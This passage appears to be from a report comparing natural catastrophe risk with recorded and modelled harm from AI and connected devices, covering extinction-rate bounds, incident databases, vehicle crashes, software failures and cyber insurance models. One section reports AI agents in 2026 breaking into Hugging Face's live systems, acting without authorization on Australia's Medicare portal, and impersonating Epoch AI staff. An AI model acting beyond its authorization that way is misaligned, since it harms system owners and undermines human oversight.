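These are the chances of humans surviving this long at a given extinction rate, not the chances that the rate is that high. What we should conclude about the rate also depends on what we believed beforehand. Suppose someone initially thought a rate of 1 in 14,000 was a hundred times more likely than a negligible one. After learning that humans have lasted 200,000 years, she should think it about 16,000 times less likely than a negligible one. If she had started with the same opinion about a rate of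 1 in 87,000, she should still think it ten times more likely than a negligible one. The looser bound, 1 in 14,000, therefore depends much less on prior beliefs.

An older starting date lowers both bounds. Counting from a Moroccan fossil about 315,000 years old gives 1 in 23,000 and 1 in 137,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago gives 1 in 140,000 and 1 in 870,000, but this makes the record of survival look better than it was. Several human species died out in that time, including *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals, and the calculation requires only that one branch survived.

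The authors then checked whether related species had died out much faster than the bounds allow, which would suggest that our survival was a fluke. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median for hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, is 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. For mammals, the highest estimate they cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, a yearly chance of about 1 in 560,000. That rate is well below the bounds for modern humans but above the strictest bound for the genus *Homo*.

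Mass extinctions are rarer still. Even a generous list has 18 in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Super-eruptions are more frequent than the 1-in-87,000 bound, but humans have survived at least four, so they can't usually cause human extinction.

### Ord's one in 10,000

Toby Ord, who derived the bound with two colleagues, estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that natural risks together carry about a 1 in 10,000 chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This total excludes naturally arising pandemics, which he counts separately. Super-eruptions account for almost all of the total. He puts the risk from asteroids and comets at about one in a million and from exploding stars at one in a billion. He says each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low.

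Ord's estimate of natural extinction risk, one in 10,000 per century, is about one in a million per year. At that rate, humans would have had an 82% chance of surviving 200,000 years, and the genus Homo a 14% chance of surviving two million. Hominin species have died out at a similar rate, with a median lifespan of 620,000 to 970,000 years implying a chance of extinction between 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 14,000 per century. On this evidence, Ord's estimate is reasonable and perhaps a little pessimistic, since modern humans are far more numerous and widespread than any earlier hominin. His estimate for AI, one in ten, is a thousand times higher.

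His figure for eruptions is harder to check. Given a 0.6% chance of a super-eruption per century, it implies that about one in sixty super-eruptions would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Humanity's survival of four is too little evidence to tell whether the true rate is one in ten, one in sixty or one in a thousand.

### The anthropic shadow

One objection is that we were bound to find a history without human extinction. If humans had died out 50,000 years ago, nobody would be here to work out the extinction rate. Ćirković and colleagues argue that this hides part of the danger, which they call the anthropic shadow.

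Applied to a thousand Earth-like worlds, their example gives each world a 50% chance of a giant eruption over a million years, and an eruption leaves survivors only 10% of the time. About 500 worlds have no eruption, and about 50 of the others have survivors. Of the 550 worlds with anyone left to study the past, only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their record. The survivors' records therefore understate the true 50% chance by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows as eruptions become deadlier, and the authors say we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for an event that would certainly kill everyone.

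The anthropic shadow mainly affects estimates for hazards whose rates come from traces on the Earth, such as ash deposits. It hardly affects asteroid surveys, because they count objects that haven't hit us yet. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom also avoid the problem by using the formation dates of habitable planets, instead of the Earth's own survival, to put an upper limit on the rate of cosmic disasters.

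Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their bound for this bias. They assumed that humans had to develop some ability, such as language or science, before they could study their own past, and recalculated the bound on the condition that this had happened before extinction. In their simplest model, the ability can arise at any time with a constant yearly chance. However small they made that chance, the looser bound rose only from about 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000, and the stricter one from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. The shift is small because, when the extinction rate is high, only species that develop the ability quickly survive to study their past. If species like ours typically lasted a thousand years, the few that developed science would have a history of about a thousand years, not 200,000.

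The bound fails in an extreme version of the model, in which science always takes, say, 195,000 years to develop. Every scientist would then find a long past, whatever the extinction rate. The paper argues that this is implausible because early science would have to be less likely than surviving for 200,000 years at a high extinction rate. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the formula above gives a survival chance of about one in 500 million. The timing of human development also seems to have been far from fixed. The paper notes that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

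Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the bound needed no correction. He compares two ways of studying a diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians learns nothing about their diet from the fact that none of them died young, because she would have found centenarians whatever they ate. If she had instead picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Thomas thinks our survival is like the second study, because nobody chose Earth for having survivors, so the fact that humans have lasted this long is evidence that the danger is low.

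Thomas argues that the factor of 5.5 is arithmetically correct but applies to a different question. Someone who already knew the true eruption rate could use it to work out how few eruptions to expect in a survivor's past, whereas we are trying to estimate the rate from the past eruptions. He gives the example of a man who flips a coin to see whether it is fair, near a dog that sometimes barks when the coin lands heads. The dog stays silent throughout. Before the man looks at his results, the silence suggests few heads, but once he has counted them, it adds nothing to what he knows about the coin. In the same way, once we have counted the eruptions in the geological record, the fact that none was fatal adds nothing to our estimate of how often they occur.

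Thomas finds a similar mistake in the test of the survival bound. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took it as given that humans reached the stage of doing science before dying out, and then asked what further evidence the 200,000 years of survival provided. But reaching that stage is also evidence of a low extinction rate. When Thomas includes it, he gets the original bound.

One step in Thomas's argument concerns what a person can learn merely from being one observer rather than another, and he expects some philosophers to reject it. The bound doesn't depend heavily on whether they are right, because even the authors' own correction changes it by less than a factor of two, except in models that make early science almost impossible.

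### Whether the past is a guide to modern civilization

Baum's objection is more serious for most purposes. He accepts that humanity's 200,000-year record of survival makes natural extinction unlikely, but points out that for most of that time people were hunter-gatherers, with no power grids, nuclear weapons or global food trade. A Carrington-size solar storm would have done almost no harm before the industrial revolution, so early humans could have lived through hundreds of them, and their survival would not show what one would do now.

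His other examples also combine a natural event with something people have built. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with an American missile-warning radar, and US forces suspected Soviet jamming. Small asteroids explode with the force of nuclear weapons, and Baum counts seven between 1990 and 2018 that prompted some kind of military reaction. The frequency of these impacts is uncertain, and *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (2025) reports estimates for ten-metre objects that range from one every 2–3 years to one every 20–40 years. Disease is another case, because a deadly infection that might have killed one isolated band in prehistory and died out with it could now travel around the world by aircraft in days.

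Baum also thinks it is a mistake to concentrate on extinction. A collapse of civilization might do lasting damage even if millions of people survived, and the fossil record can't show how likely such a collapse is. Civilization is only about 10,000 years old. Over that period, the formula that gives 1 in 87,000 a year for extinction allows a collapse rate as high as 1 in 4,300 a year, or about 2% per century. Industrial civilization has lasted perhaps 200 years, too short a time for the formula to exclude a rate of more than 1% a year. As with devices, the short record doesn't rule out a high risk, but it gives no reason to believe the risk is high.

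Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply their bound only to natural risks that have stayed the same or fallen, and they say that modern conditions could make some of these risks worse. Under that bound, a natural disease could have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of wiping out humanity only if modern life had multiplied the danger by at least 14, or by at least 870 under their strictest bound. They would attribute most of such a risk to modern life rather than to nature.

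Their reply is convincing about extinction. *Extinction of the human species* says that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans across the wide range of environments we inhabit, and leave the rest unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Eight billion people on every continent are harder to wipe out than a few scattered bands in Africa, even if many people now depend on electricity. The reply is much weaker against Baum's point about collapse, since neither side has a well-supported estimate of that risk. Baum doesn't calculate one, and argues only that the risk may be larger than earlier writers thought.

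The disagreement is partly about labels, which affect any comparison with devices. If a solar storm destroyed transformers and stopped water pumps across a continent, a reinsurer could reasonably record it as a natural disaster, although nearly all the harm would come from machines that had stopped working.

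## Recorded harm from connected devices and AI

No organisation records losses from intelligent devices the way Munich Re records losses from natural disasters. The nearest equivalents are collections of news stories about AI, crash reports that US car makers must file, official counts of deaths at work, and one-off estimates of what a few large failures cost. Most of these count events rather than deaths or financial losses.

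### Counting news stories

The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, is one of the best-known collections of AI incidents. Its editors and members of the public gather news reports of harm or near harm from AI and combine the reports about each event into one numbered entry. By mid-November 2026, the entry numbers had reached 1828.

The number of recorded AI incidents is growing quickly. Incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026). *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covers 101 new entries for August to October 2025. The February and May 2026 roundups list 108 and 109 for the next two three-month periods, and the roundup for May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026) lists 148. The database then added about 210 entries in three and a half months, or 60 a month, 78% more than the monthly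 rate a year earlier.

Part of this growth comes from where the editors chose to look. At least 15 of the 148 entries for May to July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, because Atherton went back through its local news after noticing fake election videos there. Only about four in ten of the 148 entries describe events from those three months, and a few describe events from 2020 or 2021. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The totals for past years also change as editors find older cases, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

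Atherton told Booth that the rise in entries partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI, and that press reports capture only a fraction of the harm people experience. The amount of harm also varies widely between entries. One covers a woman in Ontario who lost $14,000 to a fake celebrity video, and another covers a Taiwanese romance scam with more than 20,000 alleged victims and losses of at least $28 million.

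The entries are a poor guide to total losses because only eight of the 148 titles for May to July state a sum of money. The largest is $75 million in proceeds for scam networks linked to one AI-powered platform, and the other seven add up to between $2 million and $3 million. Deaths are just as hard to total because many of the fatal cases are allegations that a chatbot was one influence on a suicide or a killing.

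Gangu wrote mainly about machines that stop working, but the database mostly covers a different problem. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts its entries by type of harm and tags 51% of them as intentional. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 329 of the 426 incidents in one of its risk categories. In these cases, people used AI that worked well enough to deceive somebody. A language model assigns the tags, and Booth notes that the researchers have not yet fully validated the method.

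Deaths that follow a failed earthquake warning could be counted under either natural disasters or connected devices. Google's earthquake alert system for Android phones reportedly underestimated the February 2023 earthquake in Türkiye and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. Reinsurers are surely right to attribute the nearly 60,000 deaths to the earthquake. But some of those people might have lived if the system had worked as intended, though nobody has a good estimate of how many.

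### The OECD's automated count

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had about 19,533 entries in its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* in early December 2026, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database.

The monitor's method explains much of the difference. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify the events that mention AI as incidents (which have caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) or unrelated. The models also classify each article, and the event gets the most common label. A model then compares each new event with the ten most similar entries and merges any that match. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry. The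 OECD does not check whether the stories are true.

A hazard in the OECD's sense can therefore be just a warning in a newspaper. Six of the 17 newest entries in early December were hazards. One reports a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could reduce the value of the world's assets by up to $500 trillion. Another covers an announced plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. Because of the researcher's forecast alone, adding up the sums in such entries would give a loss almost 2,000 times Munich Re's yearly average for natural disasters.

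Merging doesn't catch every duplicate. A breach of Canadian government networks appears in two of the 17 entries, once on its own and once together with a British test on a simulated network. In September, the OECD monitor had two entries for the same call by AI company leaders to slow down development.

Between mid-September and early December the total rose by about 1,900, or 24 a day. But *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a presentation of the OECD's work, finds that incidents have remained a stable share of all the AI-related events that the monitor detects. This suggests that much of the growth comes from increased news coverage of AI. Harm could still be rising, since coverage has grown partly because more people use AI, and more use can cause more harm even at the same rate per user.

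### Crashes involving automated driving

Harm from cars is better recorded than harm from most other intelligent devices. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026), a research institute funded by insurers, describes this as the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation. The requirement covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under certain conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises.

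*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analysed 1,493 separate crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems between July 2021 and June 2025. Most of the vehicles were passenger cars, and in 97% of their 446 rear-end crashes, another vehicle ran into the automated one. The automated vehicle was stationary in about 60% of all the crashes in which the system was engaged. Companies must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, whoever was at fault, so the total is a poor measure of how many crashes automation caused.

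The number of these crashes involving passenger cars rose from 148 in 2022 to 295 in 2023 and 495 in 2024, and there were 434 in the first half of 2025. Companies put many more driverless cars on the road in those years. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies don't have to report how far their vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

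Later figures aren't comparable with these because the reporting rules changed in June 2025. Under the new rules, described in NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, companies generally no longer have to report a crash in which another car hits an automated one, injures nobody and does less than $1,000 of damage. The rules also remove most duplicate reports, which were common because a vehicle's manufacturer, software developer and operator could each report the same crash.

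By contrast, records of driver-assistance crashes leave out some serious ones. Consumer Reports (2026) describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when federal investigators called a month after it happened. Its cars sent data to the company, but that system wasn't designed to report crashes. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically can therefore look more dangerous than one whose cars don't. Manufacturers can also ask NHTSA to keep the description of a crash confidential, which makes it harder for outsiders to work out the cause.

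In one investigation closed in 2024, NHTSA linked Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, to 467 crashes and 14 deaths. In many of these cases, the driver had stopped paying attention. The count doesn't show whether the car or the driver caused such a death, which depends partly on how much attention a manufacturer should expect from a bored driver.

### Deaths involving industrial robots

Industrial robots have a longer record of harm. What is usually described as the first death caused by a robot occurred in 1979, when one killed a worker at a Ford foundry in Michigan. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States*, Layne (2023) searched the descriptions in a national census of workplace deaths and found 41 cases from 1992 to 2017. That is about 1.6 a year, compared with more than 5,000 American workplace deaths of all kinds in a typical year. Most of the 41 cases involved a stationary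 robot that struck the worker, often while moving under its own power.

A keyword search misses a death if the official who described it wrote "machine" instead of "robot", so the true number is probably higher. It would have to be several thousand times higher to approach the death toll from natural disasters. These deaths are also weak evidence about AI, because most industrial robots of that period repeated programmed movements and couldn't recognise a person in the way.

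### The costliest failures

The largest recorded financial losses come from ordinary software. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released a destructive program called NotPetya in Ukraine. It spread by fixed rules, without AI, and reached companies around the world within hours. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, and the drug maker Merck lost about $870 million. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

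The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 began when the security company accidentally sent its customers a faulty update. The update referred to a 21st input, but the program supplied only 20. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, put the direct loss to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, and expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of it. The worldwide loss must have been higher, since computers also crashed at hospitals, airports and small firms in many other countries. CrowdStrike's product uses machine learning to spot attacks, but AI played no part in the fault.

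This is the closest recorded event to the global shutdown that Gangu described. It reached millions of machines at once through a single supplier, as he feared, and it cost about 2% of what natural disasters cost in an average year. Technicians could repair most of the machines within days by deleting one file, but a failure that destroyed the machines would be much worse.

The deadliest failure involved the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control system, a device in the stricter sense that it acted on what it sensed. Its software, which also followed fixed rules, repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing's direct costs are commonly estimated at about $20 billion.

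In 2025, a cyber attack stopped production at the car maker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades such events, estimated the loss to the UK economy at £1.9 billion.

| Event | Estimated loss | Deaths | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | over $10 billion | none known | none |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019 | about $20 billion | 346 | none |
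| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $5.4 billion, large US firms only | none known | none in the fault |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | about $2.5 billion | none known | none known |

These four total about $38 billion. Averaged over 2017 to 2026, they caused roughly $4 billion in losses and 35 deaths a year. The true average is higher because the list leaves out several large failures and attacks and thousands of smaller ones. The estimates are less reliable than an insurer's total of paid claims, and each covers something slightly different. The Boeing figure, for instance, is mostly the cost to one company, while the Jaguar Land Rover figure includes its suppliers.

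### Fraud that uses AI

The best official figure for losses from AI itself comes from American fraud victims' complaints to the FBI. The FBI's internet crime report for 2025 records more than 22,000 AI-related complaints, with losses of about $890 million. That is about 4% of the nearly $21 billion in losses that people reported for all internet crime.

The figure could be far too low because it covers only complaints made to the FBI, mostly by Americans. Many victims are too embarrassed to complain or never learn that the voice on the phone was synthetic. If one-tenth of such losses are reported to the FBI, the American total alone is close to $9 billion.

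The FBI's figure could also overstate the losses that AI adds. A swindler who clones a grandson's voice might have got the same money without AI by imitating him. The FBI counts the whole loss in such a case, although AI may have made the fraud only slightly more likely to succeed. A fair estimate of the harm AI causes would include only the extra fraud, which nobody has measured.

### AI agents acting without authorization

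AI agents took unauthorized actions on real computer systems several times in 2026. In the most serious case, in July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The AI Incident Database has a separate entry for the incident, but Atherton's list includes no damage figure.

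In June, AI agents had also acted without authorization on the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The 148 entries that the database added from May to July don't include this case. The latest entry in mid-November concerns agents that Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing firm, was running in October. The agents tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated staff. Epoch says it did not approve the first of the three events.

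The costs of such cases are mostly investigators' time, along with repairs, replaced passwords and interrupted services. Companies rarely publish these costs, and insurers learn of them only if somebody makes a claim, so the absence of a damage figure is poor evidence that the damage was small. None of these incidents visibly caused losses on the scale of NotPetya. Whether they make a loss of control over AI more likely is a separate question that has little to do with how much they cost.

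### Gross and net harm

Natural disasters prevent very little harm, so it makes sense to count their damage without subtracting anything. Devices are different because people often buy them to prevent accidents. The gross harm from automated driving is all the harm from automated cars' crashes. The net harm is that figure minus the harm human drivers would have caused over the same distance.

The peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks at 56.7 million miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) compares Waymo's driverless taxis in US cities with human drivers in the same areas. Per mile driven with nobody at the wheel, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

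The study's estimate implies that Waymo's cars would have 15 serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. The gross harm from automated driving is then 15 serious crashes, while the net effect is 85 fewer. An incident database can include only the 15, because journalists can report only crashes that happened.

The 85% estimate is uncertain because serious crashes were rare. Its confidence interval runs from 39% to 99%, which in this example means between one crash and 61. Waymo's own researchers carried out the study, which is another reason for caution. The result applies only to Waymo's cars in the places the company has chosen to operate, and can't be transferred to Level 2 systems, which rely on a human to notice their mistakes.

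The study also covers too few miles to show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so we would expect less than one death in 56.7 million miles of human driving. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death before chance became an unlikely explanation.

The World Health Organization estimates that about 1.19 million people die on the roads each year. If automated driving prevented 1.5% of those deaths, it would save as many people as natural disasters kill in an average recent year by Munich Re's count. Connected devices could then cause thousands of deaths a year and still prevent more than they cause. This would not help the people killed by faulty cars, and courts and insurers would still have to deal with all the harm the devices caused. But someone deciding whether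 to allow the technology should care mainly about the net harm.

### What "soon" would need

On gross harm, the recorded losses from devices are still far below those from natural disasters.

| Record | Loss per year | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related fraud reported to the FBI, 2025 | about $1 billion | – |
| Four large device and software failures, averaged over 2017–2026 | about $4 billion | about 35 |
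| Natural disasters, Munich Re's ten-year average | $266 billion | 17,800 |

The first two rows are incomplete, and neither is a worldwide total. Even so, the recorded financial losses from natural disasters are roughly a hundred times larger. Deaths are several hundred times higher, or more than ten thousand times higher if heat deaths count. Nearly nine years after Gangu wrote that devices would "soon" surpass natural disasters, there is no sign in the records that they have.

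They could still catch up quickly if losses grew fast enough. Suppose that AI-caused losses were $10 billion a year and doubled every year. The time t that they would take to reach $266 billion is given by

10 × 2^t = 266, so t = log₂(26.6) ≈ 4.7 years

Both the $10 billion and the doubling are assumptions. The $10 billion is about eleven times the FBI's figure. That isn't absurd for a worldwide total, because many victims never report their losses, but no record establishes it.

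The evidence for yearly doubling is mixed. No long series of AI-caused losses exists, so it can only be tested against the number of incidents. Entries in the AI Incident Database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and by about 78% in the latest year, partly because editors searched harder. Crashes involving automated passenger cars doubled in 2023 but rose by only 68% in 2024. But Booth reports that incidents in which malicious people used AI rose eightfold between 2022 and 2025, as much as three yearly doublings would produce.

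The next table shows how many years AI-caused losses would take to reach $266 billion from each starting point.

| Starting loss | Growth of 50% a year | Growth of 78% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 8.1 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| $0.89 billion (FBI, 2025) | 14.1 | 9.9 | 8.2 |

Natural disaster losses are growing too. If they grew by 6% a year, the middle of Swiss Re's range for growth in insured losses, the shortest time in the table would increase from 4.7 to 5.2 years and the longest from 14.1 to 16.4 years.

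The bigger weakness is the assumption that losses will keep growing so fast for so long. Fraud is the only AI-caused loss with an official figure. If it doubled every year, it would equal all the internet crime losses now reported to the FBI in about four and a half years. After that, it could keep doubling only if total internet crime losses also doubled each year, but reported losses have recently grown by 20% to 35% a year. To reach $266 billion, AI would probably have to cause large losses of some other kind, such as long business interruptions or damage to physical equipment. The records contain few such losses with a known cost, and none that clearly resulted from AI, so there is no trend from which to project them.

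Losses from devices also may not grow smoothly. One very large failure could push them above losses from natural disasters in a single year, and they might then fall far below again. We can't tell from counts of past incidents how likely that is.

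## Insurers' scenarios and loss models

Insurers have to set prices and hold capital before a giant failure happens, so they can't rely on counts of past incidents. Some write a detailed scenario for one disaster and estimate its cost. Others simulate thousands of possible events, as catastrophe models do for storms.

### An attack on payment systems

One of the largest published scenarios comes from Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. In it, hackers plant malicious code in software that financial companies use to verify payments, and a routine update carries it to tens of thousands of networks. Customers can't pay for goods, banks can't clear payments, lending between banks stops, and repairs take months.

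Lloyd's (2023) estimates that this attack would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion in lost output over five years, less than 1% of what the world produces in that time. The United States would lose $1.1 trillion, China $470 billion and Japan $200 billion. The $3.5 trillion is an average of three versions of the attack, weighted by their probabilities.

| Severity | Probability | Label | Lost output over five years |
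|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 3.32% | 1 in 30 years | $2.2 trillion |
| Severe | 0.50% | 1 in 200 years | roughly $9 trillion |
| Extreme | 0.12% | 1 in 1,000 years | $16 trillion |

Lloyd's announcement gives the lowest and highest losses, and the middle one can be calculated from the average. The three probabilities add up to 3.94%. Multiplying that by $3.5 trillion gives about $140 billion, the expected loss that Lloyd's reports.

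The period the $140 billion covers is unclear. Lloyd's describes the probabilities as chances "in the next five years", but its labels fit yearly chances. A 1-in-30-year event has a 3.3% chance each year and a 16% chance over five years. The expected loss is $140 billion a year if the probabilities are yearly, and $28 billion a year if they cover five years.

The probabilities are also open to doubt. Lloyd's says only that they rest on several risk factors, and acknowledges that nobody has seen attacks of this kind. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* objects that several unprecedented attacks would have to succeed at once, against independent systems that different organisations oversee. The British government's worst case involved an attack on a single network, and it gave even that only a remote chance. The article also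 questions how the hackers could divert money through a system in which banks can't clear payments.

The objection that several attacks would have to succeed is weaker if all the systems install the same corrupted update, since one successful attack would then be enough. But a loss in the trillions would still require the disruption to last far longer than the CrowdStrike outage did.

### How often it would have to happen

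Munich Re's ten-year average for natural disasters is $266 billion a year. A $3.5 trillion attack would match it by happening once every

3,500 / 266 ≈ 13 years

or with a probability of about 7.6% a year. Lloyd's probabilities imply an attack about once every 25 years if they are yearly, and once every 127 years if they cover five years. On those figures, natural disasters cost about twice as much as this one scenario, or nearly ten times as much. Other device failures would add to the device side of the comparison, so this doesn't settle Gangu's claim.

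The calculation is also seriously flawed because it compares lost output with direct damage. Munich Re's total leaves out the goods a wrecked factory would have made, and its method would put the cost of an attack on payment systems close to zero. Lloyd's method would include the factory's lost production, but rebuilding would offset part of that loss because construction counts as output.

The break-even frequency therefore depends on how we measure the cost of natural disasters.

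| Yearly cost of natural disasters | What it covers | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|
| $266 billion | Direct damage, Munich Re's ten-year average | every 13 years |
| over $450 billion | Verisk's modelled average, which can include some lost productivity | every 8 years or less |
| over $2.3 trillion | The UN's total, with cascading and ecosystem effects | every 18 months or less |

The $450 billion is from Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report*. The last row shows how much the choice matters, but it can't be taken literally. Each loss builds up over five years, so attacks every 18 months would overlap, and damage to ecosystems mostly doesn't appear in world output.

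A fairer comparison would apply the same method to both hazards. Lloyd's and Cambridge used the same method to estimate that a pandemic would cause $13.6 trillion in lost output, almost four times the figure for the cyberattack. Their scenarios also include extreme weather that causes food and water shortages, with a commonly reported loss of $5 trillion. Both natural scenarios have a higher estimated lost output than the cyberattack, although a full comparison would also need the probability of each scenario.

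### Modelled cyber losses

Catastrophe models for cyber losses estimate damage to companies based on their software and security, much as other catastrophe models estimate damage to houses based on their building materials. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter ran three of the longest-established cyber models on a representation of the whole cyber insurance market. Its report *Behind the Firewall* (2025) gives the insured losses in the table below. The last column interpolates between the losses Verisk publishes for return periods of 20, 100 and 250 years.

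| Return period | CyberCube | Guidewire Cyence | Moody's | Natural catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 years | $24.9 billion | $9.3 billion | $6.7 billion | about $405 billion |
| 1 in 200 years | $45.6 billion | $24.1 billion | $20.1 billion | about $575 billion |

At the 1-in-200-year level, insured losses from natural catastrophes are 13 to 29 times as high as those from cyber events, based on Guy Carpenter's modelling of the 2024 market. Verisk's lower estimates for that year would reduce the ratio to between 9 and 21.

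The gap between natural catastrophe and cyber losses narrows as the events become rarer. Between the 1-in-50-year and 1-in-200-year levels, the loss from natural catastrophes rises by about 40%, while the cyber losses rise by 80% to 200%. If that pattern continued, cyber losses might equal natural catastrophe losses at some very long return period, but the models are least reliable there.

Insured losses also understate the cyber risk, because companies buy little cyber insurance. Verisk estimates that insurers cover about 38% of the economic loss from natural catastrophes, so $575 billion of insured loss implies about $1.5 trillion in total. If insurers covered only 10% to 20% of the loss from a 1-in-200-year cyber event, the share Parametrix expected for the CrowdStrike outage, the total would be between $100 billion and $460 billion. Natural catastrophes would then be 3 to 15 times as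 costly as the cyber event. This calculation is rough, because the insured share of the loss from one accident may not hold for a much larger attack.

Even $460 billion is far below the about $9 trillion that Lloyd's scenario implies for its own 1-in-200-year event. Part of the difference is that the Lloyd's figure includes five years of lost output across the economy. The rest must come from different assumptions about how far an attack spreads and how long it lasts, and no past event is large enough to show which assumptions are right.

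Insurers often care more about whether a loss would damage their market than about its size in dollars. Guy Carpenter's 1-in-200-year losses equal 120% to 277% of annual cyber premiums. *Cygenesis* (2026), by another broker, Howden Re, compares cyber losses with bad years for American property insurers, such as 2005 (Hurricane Katrina) and 2017 (Harvey, Irma and Maria). The cyber market would suffer losses that large, relative to premiums, about once every 10 to 18 years. Howden Re thinks even a moderate catastrophe year could raise cyber prices sharply, partly because ten companies provide about 87% of cyber reinsurance.

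The bad years in that comparison cluster around catastrophe losses of 40% of premiums, which would be about $7 billion for cyber. Howden Re bases its frequency for such years on a version of CyberCube's model. In Guy Carpenter's study, the Moody's model gives a loss of about that size only once in 50 years. The two studies use different versions and settings, but such a large disagreement about a fairly modest loss is a reason to distrust all the figures for larger losses.

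### Why software is harder to model than storms

Guy Carpenter concludes that all the cyber models remain "untested" on large catastrophes and depend heavily on expert judgement because data on catastrophic claims are lacking. CyberCube and Munich Re, for instance, survey security specialists about how well organisations would withstand a widespread attack, and CyberCube uses the answers in its model. This is a reasonable way to make up for the missing claims data, but specialists who have never seen such an event may all make the same mistakes.

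The shortage of data affects the models' results. Guy Carpenter attributes most of the disagreement between the models to their estimates of how many companies each event hits, and some of it to their estimates of how often events occur. The models agree fairly well on data theft, which has many precedents, but much less on the failure of a large cloud provider, which has few. Coalition, a cyber insurer, describes tests by Gallagher Re in which altering the input, such as by omitting an insured company's name or industry, changed some models' estimates by between −55% and +35%.

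Shared software also weakens insurers' usual protection against large losses, which is to spread policies over many places. An earthquake in Japan doesn't make a Florida hurricane more likely, so a reinsurer that covers both is unlikely to pay for both in the same year. But a flaw in a widely used program can halt work at companies in Tokyo and Miami within the same hour. Insurers had hoped to spread their cyber business across more countries, but Howden Re now expects the United States to account for about 65% of premiums in 2030, up from the 54% it projected in 2024.

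Unlike storms, attackers respond to defences. As companies got better at restoring their files without paying a ransom, criminals turned to stealing data and threatening to publish it. By late 2023, victims reported stolen or compromised data in over 90% of ransomware cases. Loss-model vendors then had to revise their estimates of how far attacks spread and how much they cost.

Such revisions can be large. Guy Carpenter's previous study put the 1-in-200-year loss at $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion. The next study put it at $20.1 billion to $45.6 billion, although no catastrophic event had occurred in between. Larger companies had bought more cover, and all three models had new versions. Natural catastrophe models change too, and Verisk's estimate of the 1-in-250-year loss rose from $359 billion to $606 billion between 2021 and 2026. But a building that an engineer surveyed five years ago is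 probably much the same today, while a company may have replaced most of its important software in that time.

The cyber models also have gaps that matter for Gangu's claim. Guy Carpenter says they don't yet deal properly with accidents, so they largely leave out failures like CrowdStrike's. Insurers' losses from that failure were limited because companies restored 90% of the affected systems within 12 hours, and many policies pay for lost business only after a waiting period of about that length.

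Advanced AI is mostly absent from these models. Insurance Business' *Ransomware still dominates, but systemic events are harder to model* covers a Munich Re study that lists artificial general intelligence as a possible risk more than five years away. Most insurance contracts last about a year, so insurers have little commercial reason to model a risk that distant.

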